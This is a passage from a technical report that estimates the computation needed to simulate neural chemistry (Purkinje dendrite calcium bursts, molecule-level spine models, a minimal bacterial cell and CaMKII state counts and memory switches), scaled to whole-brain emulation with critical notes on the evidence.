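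Their model has two types of calcium channel that open when the voltage rises, and two types of potassium channel, BK and SK, that open when calcium binds to them. It also has pumps that remove calcium, and two buffers, parvalbumin and calbindin. STEPS computes the membrane voltage on the same mesh as the chemistry. The voltage and the chemistry depend closely on each other because calcium ions help to open the potassium channels and carry much of the current across the membrane, as the software's manual explains in *Stochastic Calcium Burst model with GHK currents*.

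A later version by Chen, Carel and colleagues shows the sequence in a full dendrite. A burst of glutamate at 10 milliseconds opens AMPA receptors and raises the voltage. Calcium channels open in response, and the voltage peaks at about 18 and 28 milliseconds. The incoming calcium opens potassium channels, which lower the voltage. In 100 runs from the same starting point, the voltage follows nearly the same course up to the first peak. The runs then diverge as calcium begins to open the potassium channels.

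Anwar and colleagues traced the source of the variation by comparing fully random runs, fully smooth runs and mixtures of the two. The mixtures were possible because STEPS can compute one part of the model with random events and another with smooth averages. The main source was the random opening of the calcium-activated potassium channels, and uneven calcium levels along the dendrite also contributed. An earlier abstract by Anwar, Hepburn and De Schutter (2012), *A computational study of stochastic mechanisms in dendritic calcium spike generation*, helps explain why. Much of the calcium that enters binds to buffers, diffuses away or is pumped out, so only a limited amount reaches the potassium channels, and a small number of binding events controls a large current.

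When Anwar and colleagues simulated longer sections of dendrite, this noise fell, but enough remained to change the shape of the spikes. They concluded that the variation matters for the cell as a whole. The review *Purkinje cell models* points out that models of whole neurons usually assume the noise averages out over a bigger piece of dendrite, and so replace the individual channels with their average behaviour.

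This is good evidence that a smooth model of this dendrite would produce bursts that are too uniform. The simulation shows that chance alone can produce variety like that in the recordings. It is weaker evidence about a living cell, where bursts could also differ because the channels are unevenly distributed or because other molecules modify them. An emulation may not need to move every buffer molecule from voxel to voxel. A model that keeps the random channels but treats the buffers as concentrations needs less computation and might give the same spread of bursts. This is easy to test because the program can mix the two treatments. Whether the cell's function depends on the variation is a separate question.

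### How long the simulations took

Chen, Carel and colleagues report that one run simulating 500 milliseconds of even a sub-branch of the dendrite often took weeks on a single processor core. In an abstract for the 26th Annual Computational Neuroscience Meeting (2017), Chen, Hepburn and colleagues say that the simulated part was about a quarter of the dendritic tree and that the work took months on a state-of-the-art desktop computer.

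Operator splitting shortened this a great deal. Chen and De Schutter divided a sub-branch into 111,664 tetrahedra and simulated 30 milliseconds of its chemistry. They had no parallel program for the voltage yet, so they replayed the calcium influx from the earlier study. With 1,000 processes, one per core, the simulation ran 500 times as fast as the serial program. This was only half the ideal speedup because the influx created hot spots, and the other processes had to wait for the busiest one. They also simulated a complete dendritic tree of 1,044,155 tetrahedra without any influx. Its shape came from a model thickened for 3D printing, so it served only as a speed test. On this tree, 2,000 processes ran 3,600 times as fast. The speedup exceeds the number of processes mainly because each process had so little data that it fitted into the processor's fast cache memory. Asian Scientist's *Supercomputing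 Software Speeds Up Brain Simulation* quotes Chen as saying that models that used to take months now finish in hours or minutes.

STEPS 3.1 added a parallel voltage calculation, and Chen, Carel and colleagues later used STEPS 4.0 to simulate the whole burst on the full dendrite, using between 32 and 16,384 cores. Their model has 15 ordinary species, 59 reactions, 16 voltage-dependent reactions, and 5 types of channel with 27 states in total. The chemistry scaled well, but the voltage calculation never ran more than ten times as fast as on 32 cores, because every part of the membrane affects every other part electrically. The voltage calculation's share of the computing time rose from 10 percent on 32 cores to 76 percent on 16,384.

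By then each core handled only about 52 tetrahedra. Adding more cores at that point would bring the simulation of a single neuron hardly any closer to real time, though it would allow more neurons to be simulated in parallel. With 0.2-micrometre voxels and a calcium diffusion coefficient of 200 square micrometres per second, the diffusion window is about 33 microseconds. A real-time simulation would have to complete all the reactions, hops and messages of each window within that time. With 0.05-micrometre voxels, the window shrinks to 2 microseconds, about the time a single message takes to travel between two machines in a fast supercomputer network.

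Memory use also grew quickly. Storing 15 molecule counts for each of 853,193 tetrahedra takes only about 50 megabytes, but the program used about 480 megabytes on each of the 16,384 cores, or nearly 8 terabytes in total, mostly for bookkeeping. When Chen and colleagues refined the mesh to 101.6 million tetrahedra, the program used 7.77 gigabytes per core. A mesh with twice as many tetrahedra did not fit into the 12 gigabytes that each core had.

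Graphics chips might speed up these simulations, though perhaps not in proportion to their raw speed. Chen and De Schutter mention earlier programs for such chips that ran between 50 and more than 100 times as fast as serial ones, but these programs divide space into cubes, which may fit the shape of real dendrites poorly. STEPS 4.0 ran only on ordinary processors. Chen and colleagues profiled its main routines and found that the reaction and diffusion routines are limited mostly by how fast data arrives from memory, so a chip with more arithmetic units would speed them up only if it also delivered data faster.

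### From one dendrite to a brain

The serial runs allow a rough estimate for a whole brain. Taking "weeks" as three weeks for 500 milliseconds, one biological second needs six weeks on one core, or 3.6 million core-seconds. A Purkinje tree with 10 millimetres of branches averaging 1 micrometre in diameter has a volume of about 8,000 cubic micrometres, so a quarter of it has 2,000. A brain of 1.2 million cubic millimetres contains 6 × 10^11 pieces of that size:

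6 × 10^11 pieces × 3.6 × 10^6 core-seconds per biological second ≈ 2 × 10^18 cores

If a core that mostly waits for memory does about 10^9 useful operations per second, this comes to 2 × 10^27 FLOP/s. El Capitan would need about 35 years to simulate one biological second, and longer if memory also limited its speed. Using the core's peak speed instead would raise the figure to 10^28 FLOP/s or more. Using the parallel program would lower it slightly, because that program runs 3,600 times faster on 2,000 cores and so uses 1.8 times less core time. The volume and the three weeks are both guesses, so the result could easily be off by a factor of ten in either direction. Scaling by volume also treats all brain tissue like a Purkinje dendrite, which contains an unusually large amount of calcium buffer.

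Sandberg and Bostrom estimated 10^25 FLOP/s for the metabolome, with 100 species per compartment. The dendrite simulation has only 15 species, yet scaled up to a brain it needs about 200 times as much computation. Part of the difference comes from its finer mesh. The tetrahedra average about 0.009 cubic micrometres, so a brain would contain 1.3 × 10^17 of them, 13 times the number of compartments in the 2008 table. With 15 species, 30,000 steps per second and the same 1,000 operations, Sandberg and Bostrom's formula gives 6 × 10^25 FLOP/s. The remaining factor of nearly 40 probably arises because a real program has to recalculate rates and fetch scattered data after every event. The criticism that 10^25 is too high for what the metabolome row describes therefore holds for an efficient rate-equation model in coarse compartments, but not for the kind of random simulation that researchers have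 built.

A newer version of STEPS gives a much higher figure for the sending side of the synapse. It can represent vesicles, which are far too large to treat as points. *Vesicle and reaction-diffusion hybrid modeling with STEPS* (2024) reports that a detailed model of one axon terminal took 7.3 seconds per millisecond of biological time, with parallel computing making it about 50 times as fast. If that speedup is relative to a single core, one terminal needs about 365,000 core-seconds per biological second. For 4 × 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, at 10^9 operations per core-second, the total is 1.5 to 4 × 10^29 FLOP/s. This happens to be close to Markram's figure, although it covers only one side of each synapse.

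### What the reaction list leaves out

The burst model's chemistry is almost entirely limited to calcium and the molecules that bind, carry or remove it. It leaves out the cell's internal calcium stores, its energy supply and the enzymes that change synaptic strength. The mesh, made from light microscopy, includes the trunk and branches but no spines. Chen and colleagues expect that a mesh with all the visible spines would need 10 to 100 times as many tetrahedra. If the computation required grew in proportion, the estimate of 2 × 10^27 would rise to between 10^28 and 10^29, even without additional reactions.

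Simulating more kinds of protein would take less computation than one might expect, because the number of hops depends less on the number of species than on how many molecules there are and how fast they move. A cubic micrometre of brain contains about 800,000 protein molecules. If all of them diffused at 10 square micrometres per second, they would make roughly ten times as many hops as the calcium buffers in the worked example, but many proteins are anchored in place and never hop.

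ATP, a small molecule and the cell's main energy carrier, has a concentration of a few millimolar and diffuses quickly, so it alone would make a few hundred times as many hops as the buffers. Simulating each hop would gain almost nothing, because a voxel of this mesh contains more than 10,000 ATP molecules and their number fluctuates by only about 1 percent. The voxel method takes the most computation for abundant, fast-diffusing molecules like ATP, where it is least useful, so any sensible whole-cell model would treat ATP as a concentration.

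The case for counting molecules is stronger for the missing enzymes, which the OIST group has modelled separately, in single spines. At the synapses that Purkinje cells receive from parallel fibres, the thin axons of the cerebellum's small granule cells, a calcium signal can cause long-term depression, a lasting loss of AMPA receptors. In a model by Antunes and De Schutter, three enzymes activate one another in a loop that sustains itself once started. The average over many runs reproduces a gradual response measured in experiments, in which larger calcium signals remove more receptors. In a single spine, however, the loop either starts or doesn't. The same weak calcium signal can have either result, and a stronger signal only makes depression more likely.

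The randomness comes mostly from the enzyme network and much less from noise in the calcium signal. Antunes and De Schutter varied the number of molecules in the spine and found that both the graded average and the spine's ability to stay undepressed without a signal depend critically on that number. A rate equation for one spine would not capture this. But the spine ends up either depressed or not, and in the model the probability of each outcome depends only on the strength and duration of the calcium signal. For this synapse, a table of those probabilities and one random draw might replace the whole network.

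## A dendritic spine simulated molecule by molecule

The voxel method misses reactions once its voxels are only a few times wider than a protein, and some parts of a synapse are not much wider than that. The gap between the two cells is about 20 nanometres wide, and the narrowest spine necks are about 40. At this scale, modellers usually track molecules as moving points. MCell is a widely used program for this, and *MCell4 with BioNetGen* (Husar, Ordyan and colleagues, 2024) describes its current version.

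### Steps and collisions

In every time step, MCell does three things with each molecule that can move:

1. It draws a random direction and distance, using the distribution that diffusion predicts for that kind of molecule.
2. It traces the path through the cell. If the path meets a membrane, the molecule bounces off, passes into the surface or may react with a membrane protein at that spot.
3. It looks for possible reaction partners within a fixed radius of the path. For each one, it draws a random number between 0 and 1, and the two molecules react if the number falls below a set probability.

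The membranes are meshes of triangles, which modellers can build from electron microscope images. Each triangle is divided into smaller tiles, and each tile holds at most one membrane molecule.

The length of the time step depends on how much spatial detail the modeller wants. The mean squared displacement after a time t is 6Dt, as in the voxel method, so a molecule typically moves a distance s in the time

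t = s²/6D

For s = 10 nanometres and D = 100 square micrometres per second, this gives a step of 0.17 microseconds, or about six million steps per biological second. Halving s quadruples the number of steps. MCell's usual step of 1 microsecond is short enough for proteins, but a calcium ion would move 36 nanometres in that time, nearly the width of the narrowest neck. *Computational reconstitution of spine calcium transients from individual proteins* (Bartol, Keller and colleagues, 2015) therefore used a step of 0.1 microseconds for calcium, which reduces the distance to 11 nanometres.

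The reaction probability has to reproduce the rate constant k that biochemists measure in a test tube. Suppose a calcium ion moves a distance L in one step, among buffer molecules at concentration c. With a reaction radius r, it passes c × πr²L of them on average, and it should bind one with probability c × kt. The probability per encounter is therefore

p = kt/(πr²L)

For the main buffer in the 2015 model, with r = 5 nanometres and a step of 0.1 microseconds, p is about 5 percent. A free ion takes about 500 steps and passes about 20 buffer molecules before one captures it. Since L grows only as the square root of t, so does p, and with a long enough step p would exceed 1 and the simulation would miss reactions. MCell warns the user when this happens and estimates how many reactions it has missed.

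The simulated molecules inside the cell take up no space, so they can pass through one another. The simulation therefore accounts for crowding only if the modeller lowers the diffusion constants or adjusts the reaction rates.

### Skipping the uneventful steps

Most steps only move a molecule a few nanometres. Green's function reaction dynamics, which the program eGFRD uses, is designed to skip these steps. A Green's function here is a formula for where a diffusing molecule is likely to be after a given time. The program draws an otherwise empty sphere around each molecule, uses the formula to choose a random time at which the molecule first reaches the edge, and moves it there in one jump. Two molecules that are close together share a region, and the formula for that region includes the chance that they react.

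A molecule with diffusion coefficient D takes an average of R²/6D to diffuse from the centre of a sphere of radius R to its edge. The six free calcium ions in a resting spine of 0.1 cubic micrometres are about 0.26 micrometres apart, so each could have its own sphere with a radius of 0.13 micrometres. If D is 100 square micrometres per second, a single jump to the edge would cover an average of 27 microseconds, about 160 times as long as a step that resolves 10 nanometres.

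But the ions share the spine with molecules that can bind them. The 2015 model has about 75,000 calcium buffer molecules per cubic micrometre, roughly 24 nanometres apart. Spheres that avoid them have radii of about 12 nanometres, so the average jump lasts only 0.24 microseconds. In a model with all 800,000 proteins per cubic micrometre, neighbours would be about 11 nanometres apart, centre to centre. If the proteins were 5 nanometres wide, each would have about 3 nanometres to move freely. Proteins diffuse more slowly than ions, but a jump would still last only about 0.15 microseconds. That is shorter than MCell's ordinary step, and a jump takes more work to compute. Event-driven jumps are therefore most useful for sparse molecules in nearly empty space rather than in a crowded spine.

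### Calcium in 88 reconstructed spines

Bartol and colleagues asked whether the proteins known to handle calcium, whose properties biochemists had measured in isolation, could together produce the calcium signals seen in living spines. They started from a block of hippocampus measuring 6 by 6 by 5 micrometres, which electron microscopists had cut into 100 slices. The reconstruction contains two stretches of dendrite with 88 complete spines, along with the surrounding axons and glia. The average spine head has a volume of 0.03 cubic micrometres, less than a third of the 0.1 used in this report's earlier calculations.

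The model has AMPA and NMDA receptors in the postsynaptic densities, and voltage-dependent calcium channels, pumps and exchangers in the membranes. The cytosol contains calbindin, a mobile buffer, and a generic immobile buffer that represents all other calcium-binding proteins. A synaptic event begins with the release of 1,500 glutamate molecules into the synaptic cleft. A separate program, NEURON, computed the voltage in advance, so calcium in the simulation cannot affect the voltage.

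The table gives the peak of free calcium in one medium-sized spine, in micromolar, averaged over the trials in which any calcium entered:

| Stimulus | With calbindin | Without calbindin |
|---|---|---|
| Glutamate alone | about 1 | 2.6 |
| A voltage pulse travelling back from the cell body | 2.2 | 6.5 |
| Glutamate, then the pulse 10 milliseconds later | 4.0 | nearly 13 |

The spine model cited earlier gave nearly the same peak for glutamate alone, and a peak about twice as high for glutamate combined with a voltage rise. This spine has a volume of 0.016 cubic micrometres, so 4 micromolar is only about 40 ions, compared with an average of one at rest.

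In many trials of the first two stimuli, no calcium entered. After a release of glutamate and a voltage pulse, usually no more than one NMDA receptor had bound the two glutamate molecules it needs to open. The spine's calcium signal can therefore depend on a single channel, and a smooth average would describe almost none of the individual trials. The variation is somewhat larger in the simulations than it would be in a single spine, because each run also placed the proteins afresh.

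The match with experiment is weaker evidence than it first appears, because Bartol and colleagues adjusted nine parameters, within ranges they considered realistic, until the simulated signals resembled recordings by Sabatini and colleagues. A measured ratio between two kinds of pump reduced the free choices to seven. They fitted the model to four numbers at each of three dye concentrations, then averaged these twelve numbers to four for the final refinement. Seven adjustable values can fit four numbers in many ways. Bartol and colleagues searched manually and found no other good fit, but they acknowledge that they cannot rule one out. The best fit also needed about three times as many calcium pumps in the spine membrane as biochemical estimates suggest. They think spines probably do have unusually many, though faster pumps or a protein missing from the model would also explain the result.

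The most useful finding for experimenters is that the simulated calcium-measuring dye binds too slowly to follow the first rapid rise in calcium, so the usual calculation underestimates the peak. Rate equations with the same binding rates would also show this delay without simulating single molecules, but reproducing the cases where no calcium enters requires channels that open at random.

Some reactions further along may not respond to the fast part of the calcium signal. *Calcium dynamics in small spaces*, a review, describes a 2019 model in which the cAMP/PKA pathway, a chain of signalling molecules, adds up slower calcium changes but does not respond to rapid oscillations. The model treats the cell as one well-mixed compartment, which is reasonable for a pathway this slow.

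### What one spine costs

A later MCell4 model has a measured run time. *A spatial model of autophosphorylation of CaMKII* (2025), by Bartol, Ordyan and colleagues, simulates the same medium-sized spine with the enzyme CaMKII added, which has too many possible states for any computer to list. The spine contains 60 assemblies of CaMKII, 290 calmodulin molecules, 15 NMDA receptors and one voltage-dependent calcium channel. It sits on a cylinder 1.5 micrometres long, which represents the dendrite and contains another 10,300 calmodulin molecules.

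Each set of conditions required 50 simulations of 11 seconds, which took 7 to 10 days on 50 computers. MCell4 runs on a single processor core, so if each computer handled one simulation, simulating one biological second took 55,000 to 79,000 core-seconds. At the 10^9 useful operations per core-second assumed for the Purkinje dendrite, simulating one spine and its piece of dendrite in real time would take 5.5 to 7.9 × 10^13 FLOP/s.

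The simulation's running time can also be used to check Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 assumption of 1,000 operations per entity per step. With the usual 1-microsecond step, each step took 55 to 79 milliseconds of computing. About 27,000 of the molecules can move, nearly all of them calmodulin or calbindin, so each mobile molecule took 2 to 3 microseconds of computing per step, or 2,000 to 3,000 operations. The 2008 assumption was too low by a factor of two or three, which is close for a guess made without such data.

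The total for a brain depends on what counts as one unit, because the dendritic cylinder makes up 97 percent of the simulated volume:

| Unit | Number in a brain | FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|
| The spine alone, charged by its share of the volume | 4 × 10^14 to 10^15 | 6 × 10^26 to 2 × 10^27 |
| The spine and cylinder as simulated, one per synapse | 4 × 10^14 to 10^15 | 2 to 8 × 10^28 |
| The same mixture filling 1.2 million cubic millimetres | 2 × 10^15 | 1.1 to 1.6 × 10^29 |

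The middle row would start at about 6 × 10^27 using the lower figure of 10^14 synapses, which is also cited. All three rows assume that every synapse resembles this one and is always active enough to need the full simulation. They leave out the sending side of the synapse, and the first two also leave out most of the rest of the cell. El Capitan would take between 400 and 1,400 years to simulate one biological second at the middle row's estimate.

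The last row is the fairest comparison with the Purkinje dendrite, whose chemistry came to 2 × 10^27 FLOP/s when scaled up by volume. The particle method needs about 50 to 80 times as much computing, mainly because it moves molecules so often. A calbindin molecule would hop between voxels 0.2 micrometres wide about 4,000 times a second, whereas MCell moves it a million times a second.

### Faster programs

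Published speeds for particle programs mostly compare one version with another. Husar and colleagues found that MCell4 ran about 10 times as fast as its predecessor on a CaMKII model, and 35 times as fast on a model of proteins that clump together in the postsynaptic density. On models with fewer than about a hundred reactions, it was no faster than the older MCell3. Chen and colleagues cite speed gains from using more processors, including a sixfold gain on 11 threads for ReaDDy 2, another particle program. They also report that pSpatiocyte, which moves individual molecules over a fixed lattice, ran 7,686 times as fast on 663,552 cores as on 64, about three-quarters of the ideal gain.

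That result shows that a supercomputer can handle a very large volume efficiently, but running in real time is harder, as it was for the Purkinje dendrite. Each step would have to finish within 1 microsecond, which leaves no time for messages between computers, so one spine would have to fit on one chip. Even then, starting a new batch of work on a graphics chip takes a few microseconds.

The slow pace also limits what researchers can study today. Potentiation lasts for hours, and simulating one hour at the speed of the 2025 run would take six to nine years.

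### How many molecules a full model would hold

The MCell spines contain only a small selection of a synapse's proteins. In 2014 Benjamin Wilhelm and colleagues published an inventory of nerve terminals from rat brain, reporting an average of about 300,000 protein molecules per terminal. On the receiving side, a density of 800,000 proteins per cubic micrometre implies about 13,000 in the medium-sized spine and 80,000 in a spine of 0.1 cubic micrometres. A complete model of one synapse would therefore track between 300,000 and 400,000 protein molecules.

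At 2,500 operations per molecule per step and a million steps per second, this simulation takes somewhat less than 10^15 FLOP/s per synapse. For 4 × 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, the total is 3 × 10^29 to 10^30 FLOP/s, close to the estimate for tracking every protein in the brain. Accounting for anchored proteins would lower the total, but also tracking ions and metabolites would raise it a great deal.

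A more immediate obstacle is the lack of measurements. Helm and colleagues extended the counting to spines in 2021, covering more than a hundred proteins, but counting proteins does not show how fast they react or with what. The 2015 calcium model has only nine kinds of protein, including a generic one, yet it needed 85 parameters. Researchers had measured 69 of these at about 24 degrees, and the modellers had to adjust them to 34.

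### A bacterium the size of a spine

Biologists have come closer to a complete model for a very small bacterium, JCVI-syn3A. Researchers at the J. Craig Venter Institute built it by removing nearly every gene it could do without in the laboratory, leaving 493. A cell 400 nanometres across has a volume of 0.034 cubic micrometres, about the same as an average spine head in the hippocampal block. It contains over 77,000 proteins, packed nearly three times as densely as in brain tissue.

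Thornburg, Bianchi and colleagues (2022) simulated a minimal cell's metabolism, the copying of its genes into RNA and the making of its proteins in *Fundamental behaviors emerge from simulations of a living minimal cell*. Their model has 7,765 kinds of molecule and intermediate, and more than 7,200 reactions. Individual proteins and RNA molecules move at random over a lattice, as in the voxel method, while rate equations track the concentrations of metabolites. The same division would suit a spine, with ATP treated as a concentration.

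Simulating 20 minutes of the cell's life took 8 hours on one V100 graphics chip. The simulated RNA molecules lasted about as long as those in a related bacterium, and about 45 percent of the ribosomes, the machines that make proteins, were active at once, which is within the range for slow-growing *E. coli*. These are reasonable checks, but both compare the simulation with other species. A version without spatial detail needed less computing and covered the whole life cycle. In 33 of its 207 runs, the cell ran out of a molecule it needs to take up and break down sugar.

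In *Bringing the genetically minimal cell to life on a computer in 4D*, Thornburg, Maytin and colleagues (2026) extended the spatial model to a full cycle of growth and division. According to University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign's *Team simulates a living cell that grows and divides*, copying the chromosome slowed the program so much that it needed a graphics chip to itself, while a second chip handled everything else. National Science Foundation's *From 1 cell to 2, researchers have simulated the entire cell division process* gives four to six days for each run, or 8 to 12 chip-days per 105-minute cycle. (The bacterium has also attracted modellers who want much finer detail, as in *Molecular dynamics simulation of an entire cell*.)

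On average, the simulated cycle lasted within two minutes of the real one. This is impressive for a model with so many parts, but it is not a fully independent prediction, because the researchers used fluorescence images to constrain the cell's growth and repeatedly refined the model against experiments. About a fifth of the bacterium's protein-coding genes still have no clear function, so the model can get the timing right without every protein having its correct role.

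The 2022 model used 24 chip-seconds per biological second, and the 2026 model used 110 to 165. If each synapse in a human brain needed as much, simulating them all in real time would take 10^16 to 2 × 10^17 graphics chips. At 1.5 to 2 × 10^13 FLOP/s per chip, their combined peak speed would be 10^29 to 3 × 10^30 FLOP/s. The programs probably use only a fraction of that peak, so the arithmetic they actually perform would be lower.

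The 2026 bacterial model runs 55 to 82 times slower than the living cell, whereas the MCell spine runs 55,000 to 79,000 times slower. Graphics chips account for part of this thousandfold difference. The bacterial model also treats metabolites as concentrations and doesn't have to resolve calcium moving through a narrow neck. Its success makes a complete spine model look more practical, but the same shortcuts may not work near an open calcium channel.

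Husar and colleagues tested one such shortcut in a model of a circadian clock, in which two proteins control each other's production. A hybrid version that treated one protein as a concentration ran four times as fast. When all molecules diffused quickly, every method gave the same rhythm. At a realistic protein speed of 10 square micrometres per second, the full particle model oscillated faster than the hybrid, because newly made proteins gathered near their genes before spreading out. But to save computing time, the researchers had made the reactions about a million times faster than in the original clock. At the original rates, the proteins would probably have had ample time to mix.

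A protein diffusing at that speed crosses the medium-sized spine in about a millisecond. If its reactions take much longer than that, the protein will usually be evenly spread unless something anchors it, and a model can then leave out its position. Calcium concentration beside an open channel changes within microseconds, so a model of that small region needs spatial detail even if the rest of the spine does not.

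## CaMKII, an enzyme with more states than a computer can list

Tracking the positions of molecules takes a lot of computation, but CaMKII poses a different problem, which would remain even in a perfectly mixed spine. A single copy of this enzyme can take so many forms that no modeller could write an equation for each. The enzyme makes up as much as 2 percent of all brain protein, according to Pharris, Patel and colleagues (2019), in *A multi-state model of the CaMKII dodecamer suggests a role for calmodulin*. Neuroscientists have proposed for almost forty years that it stores memories.

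### Counting the states

CaMKII's twelve subunits form two stacked rings of six. Each subunit has a catalytic part, which attaches phosphates, and a regulatory part that blocks it until calmodulin binds. The phosphate that keeps a subunit active after calmodulin leaves sits at a site called T286, where an active neighbour in the ring attaches it. *Ca2+ Requirements for Long-Term Depression Are Frequency Sensitive in Purkinje Cells*, a model from 2018, reduces this to five states per subunit:

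1. inactive
2. active, with calmodulin bound
3. phosphorylated at T286, with calmodulin still bound
4. phosphorylated at T286, with calmodulin gone
5. phosphorylated at a second site as well, T305

If each subunit can be in any of the five states, the number of configurations is

5^12 = 244,140,625

Some of these are the same arrangement seen from another angle. Counting each arrangement once leaves about 20 million, a twelfth as many. But a sixth state per subunit would multiply the total by nine and cancel most of that reduction.

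Including the molecules that bind to CaMKII makes the number of states much larger. Calmodulin has four binding sites for calcium, and modellers commonly distinguish nine forms of it. *Interactions between calmodulin and neurogranin govern the dynamics of CaMKII* combines these nine with the presence or absence of one phosphate, which gives more than 18^12 configurations, or about 10^15. *Biophysical attributes that affect CaMKII activation* allows 20 states per subunit and counts 10,668,140 forms for one ring of six, after removing duplicates. Pharris and colleagues also include changes in each subunit's shape, and estimate 32 billion states per ring and 10^20 for the whole enzyme.

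### Rules in place of a list

A rate-equation model needs one equation for every chemical species, and each distinct form of the enzyme counts as a separate species. The usual form of Gillespie's algorithm also starts from a complete list of species and reactions. *Exact Hybrid Particle/Population Simulation of Rule-Based Models of Biochemical Systems* (Hogg, Harris and colleagues, 2014) puts the practical limit for such lists at around 10,000 reactions. Even the five-state model of CaMKII would have hundreds of millions. Generating the list is also slow, because the program must check each new species against those it has already found. *Multi-state Modeling of Biomolecules* (Stefan, Bartol and colleagues, 2014) cites an estimate that generating the list for a simplified CaMKII, with ten subunits and six states each, would take 290 years on one processor.

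Almost all of that work would be wasted. Estimates of the number of CaMKII assemblies in a synapse range from about 30 to 450, so at most 450 of the 20 million forms can exist there at once. A rate equation would assign a tiny fraction of a molecule to each of the others.

Most reactions depend on only a few features of a molecule, so rule-based modelling can describe them without listing every state. For example, a given form of calmodulin binds an unphosphorylated subunit at the same rate whatever states the other subunits are in. In the five-state model, one rule for binding to a particular subunit replaces 5^11 separate reactions, or about 49 million. Modellers call this principle "don't care, don't write". A rule can include neighbouring subunits when they affect the reaction. In the model by Pharris and colleagues, a subunit can receive a phosphate at T286 only if it meets four conditions: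 it has none there yet, it is active, it is not folded against the enzyme's hub, and a neighbour in the same ring is also active and unfolded.

The rules only describe the model. A network-free simulator can run it without ever generating the list, by storing each molecule that is present along with the current state of its parts. It follows Gillespie's algorithm, but draws a rule instead of a reaction from a list, and then picks at random the molecules to which the rule will apply. This gives the same statistics as simulating the complete list. Hogg and colleagues explain that the memory required grows with the number of molecules, and the time per event with the number of rules, not with the number of possible reactions. The difference in memory is enormous, assuming eight bytes for each number in the list:

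| Model | Configurations | Memory for one number per configuration | Memory for the state of one enzyme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five states per subunit | 2.4 × 10^8 | 2 gigabytes | 28 bits |
| Eighteen states per subunit | 1.2 × 10^15 | 9,300 terabytes | 51 bits |
| Pharris and colleagues | about 10^20 | 800 million terabytes | 67 bits |

The second list would already exceed El Capitan's memory. But storing only the current states of 80 enzymes takes less than 700 bytes, even in the most detailed model, just as writing down one of 10^20 possible numbers takes only twenty digits.

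### The cost of every event

Rules don't reduce the number of events that must be simulated. In the model by Pharris and colleagues, a subunit with no calmodulin and no phosphate opens into its active shape about 20,000 times per second and closes after a tenth of a microsecond. A spine with 80 enzymes has 960 subunits, so at rest it would have about 38 million openings and closings per second. At 1,000 operations per event, simulating them all would take 4 × 10^10 FLOP/s per spine, and between 1.5 × 10^25 and 4 × 10^25 FLOP/s for all the synapses in a brain. Simulating this one enzyme, even while it is almost entirely inactive, would therefore take more computation than Sandberg and Bostrom estimated for the entire metabolome.

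Most of this computation is avoidable. Subunits open and close so much faster than the enzyme's other changes that a modeller can replace these events with an average, treating an unbound subunit as open 0.2 percent of the time. At rest, the most frequent remaining event would be a subunit folding against the hub, which happens roughly 1,200 times per second in the whole spine. This would reduce the computation for a resting brain to about 10^21 FLOP/s, although calcium signals would add many more events while they last.

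Hogg and colleagues describe another way to save computing resources, which is to keep individual records for complicated molecules like CaMKII but only a count for simple, plentiful ones. Some mathematical methods can also shrink a rule-based model without changing its results, but they work well only when the parts of a molecule have little influence on one another. In CaMKII, the state of one subunit strongly affects its neighbour.

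### Lisman's memory switch

Whether an emulation needs any of this detail depends on what CaMKII does. In 1984 Francis Crick asked how a memory can last for years when the molecules in a synapse last for days. *Oligomer logic of memory molecules* (Rudy, 2026) recounts his suggestion that new molecules might replace old ones one at a time "without altering the overall state of the structure". John Lisman independently proposed a mechanism of this kind in 1985, based on an enzyme that phosphorylates other copies of itself, and later identified CaMKII as the likely candidate.

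Miller, Zhabotinsky and colleagues (2005), in *The Stability of a Stochastic CaMKII Switch*, simulated a version of this idea with realistic numbers of molecules. CaMKII adds phosphates at T286, and another enzyme, PP1 (protein phosphatase 1), removes them. Two features of the chemistry can produce two stable states at resting calcium:

- The first phosphate on a ring is slow to appear, because two neighbouring subunits must bind calmodulin at the same time. This happens about once every 3.5 hours per ring. Each further phosphate needs only one calmodulin and takes about 4 minutes.
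- PP1 is easily overloaded. When there are few phosphates, it removes a new one in about 5 minutes. When there are many, PP1 is so busy that a new one lasts almost an hour.

When the switch is off, PP1 removes most stray phosphates before they can spread. A two-second pulse of high calcium turns the switch on, and the rings then gain phosphates faster than PP1 can remove them. The enzymes take up to an hour after the pulse to settle into this new state.

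The model also replaces each CaMKII assembly after an average of 30 hours, in line with measurements, and each new one arrives without phosphates. When the switch is on, the new assembly usually gains phosphates because PP1 is overloaded. The switch fails if too many rings lose their phosphates before new rings can gain them. In one run with four assemblies, four replacements happened in the three hours before a failure, although the average was one every 7.5 hours.

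A switch with four assemblies lasted for days to weeks, one with eight for months, and one with sixteen for about a human lifetime. Each extra assembly nearly doubled the lifetime, for the same reason that getting one more head in a row takes about twice as many coin tosses on average. Starting from one week with four assemblies, twelve doublings give about 80 years with sixteen. If the pattern continued up to 30 assemblies, which Miller and colleagues give as the number in a typical synapse, the switch would last around a million years. Slow changes in the synapse's chemistry would then threaten the memory more than random failure would.

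The switch is sensitive to such changes. With an average of sixteen assemblies, its lifetime fell below ten years when the number of CaMKII assemblies varied between 14 and 18 and the number of PP1 molecules drifted slowly between 8 and 24. The synapse would have to keep its long-term average calcium within several percent and replace lost CaMKII within minutes. Miller and colleagues also set poorly measured parameters to values that produced two stable states. Their calculation shows that a few dozen molecules could hold a memory for a lifetime, but it is weak evidence that they do. *A spatial model of autophosphorylation of CaMKII* makes a similar criticism of switch models in general, arguing that they are based on an appealing idea rather than on the measured reactions.

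### What CaMKII does in living synapses

Recent experiments suggest that CaMKII's activity helps start potentiation but does not maintain it. *LTP induction by structural rather than enzymatic functions of CaMKII* (Tullis, Larsen and colleagues, 2023) found that even the start depends on the enzyme binding to GluN2B, a part of the NMDA receptor, rather than on its catalytic activity. Earlier experiments could not separate the two roles, because every method of blocking the activity also interfered with the binding.

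*LTP expression mediated by autonomous activity of GluN2B-bound CaMKII* (2024) divides the process into three phases. CaMKII binds to GluN2B in the first five minutes. Potentiation then requires the bound enzyme's catalytic activity for a short time, but no longer requires it from about fifteen minutes onwards. CaMKII might still help to maintain the synapse by staying bound, but this mechanism would differ from Lisman's.

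One of the three studies supporting the structural role used a mutation that was supposed to block catalytic activity without affecting binding. *The CaMKII D135N mutation blocks kinase activity and reduces GluN2B binding* (2026) shows that it affects both. This makes that study's evidence less secure, but the other two used different tools and do not depend on the mutation. There is also disagreement about the later phases. The review *CaMKII as a Multimodal Signalling Hub in Neural Connectivity and Vulnerability* still describes catalytic activity as critical for stabilising a strengthened synapse.

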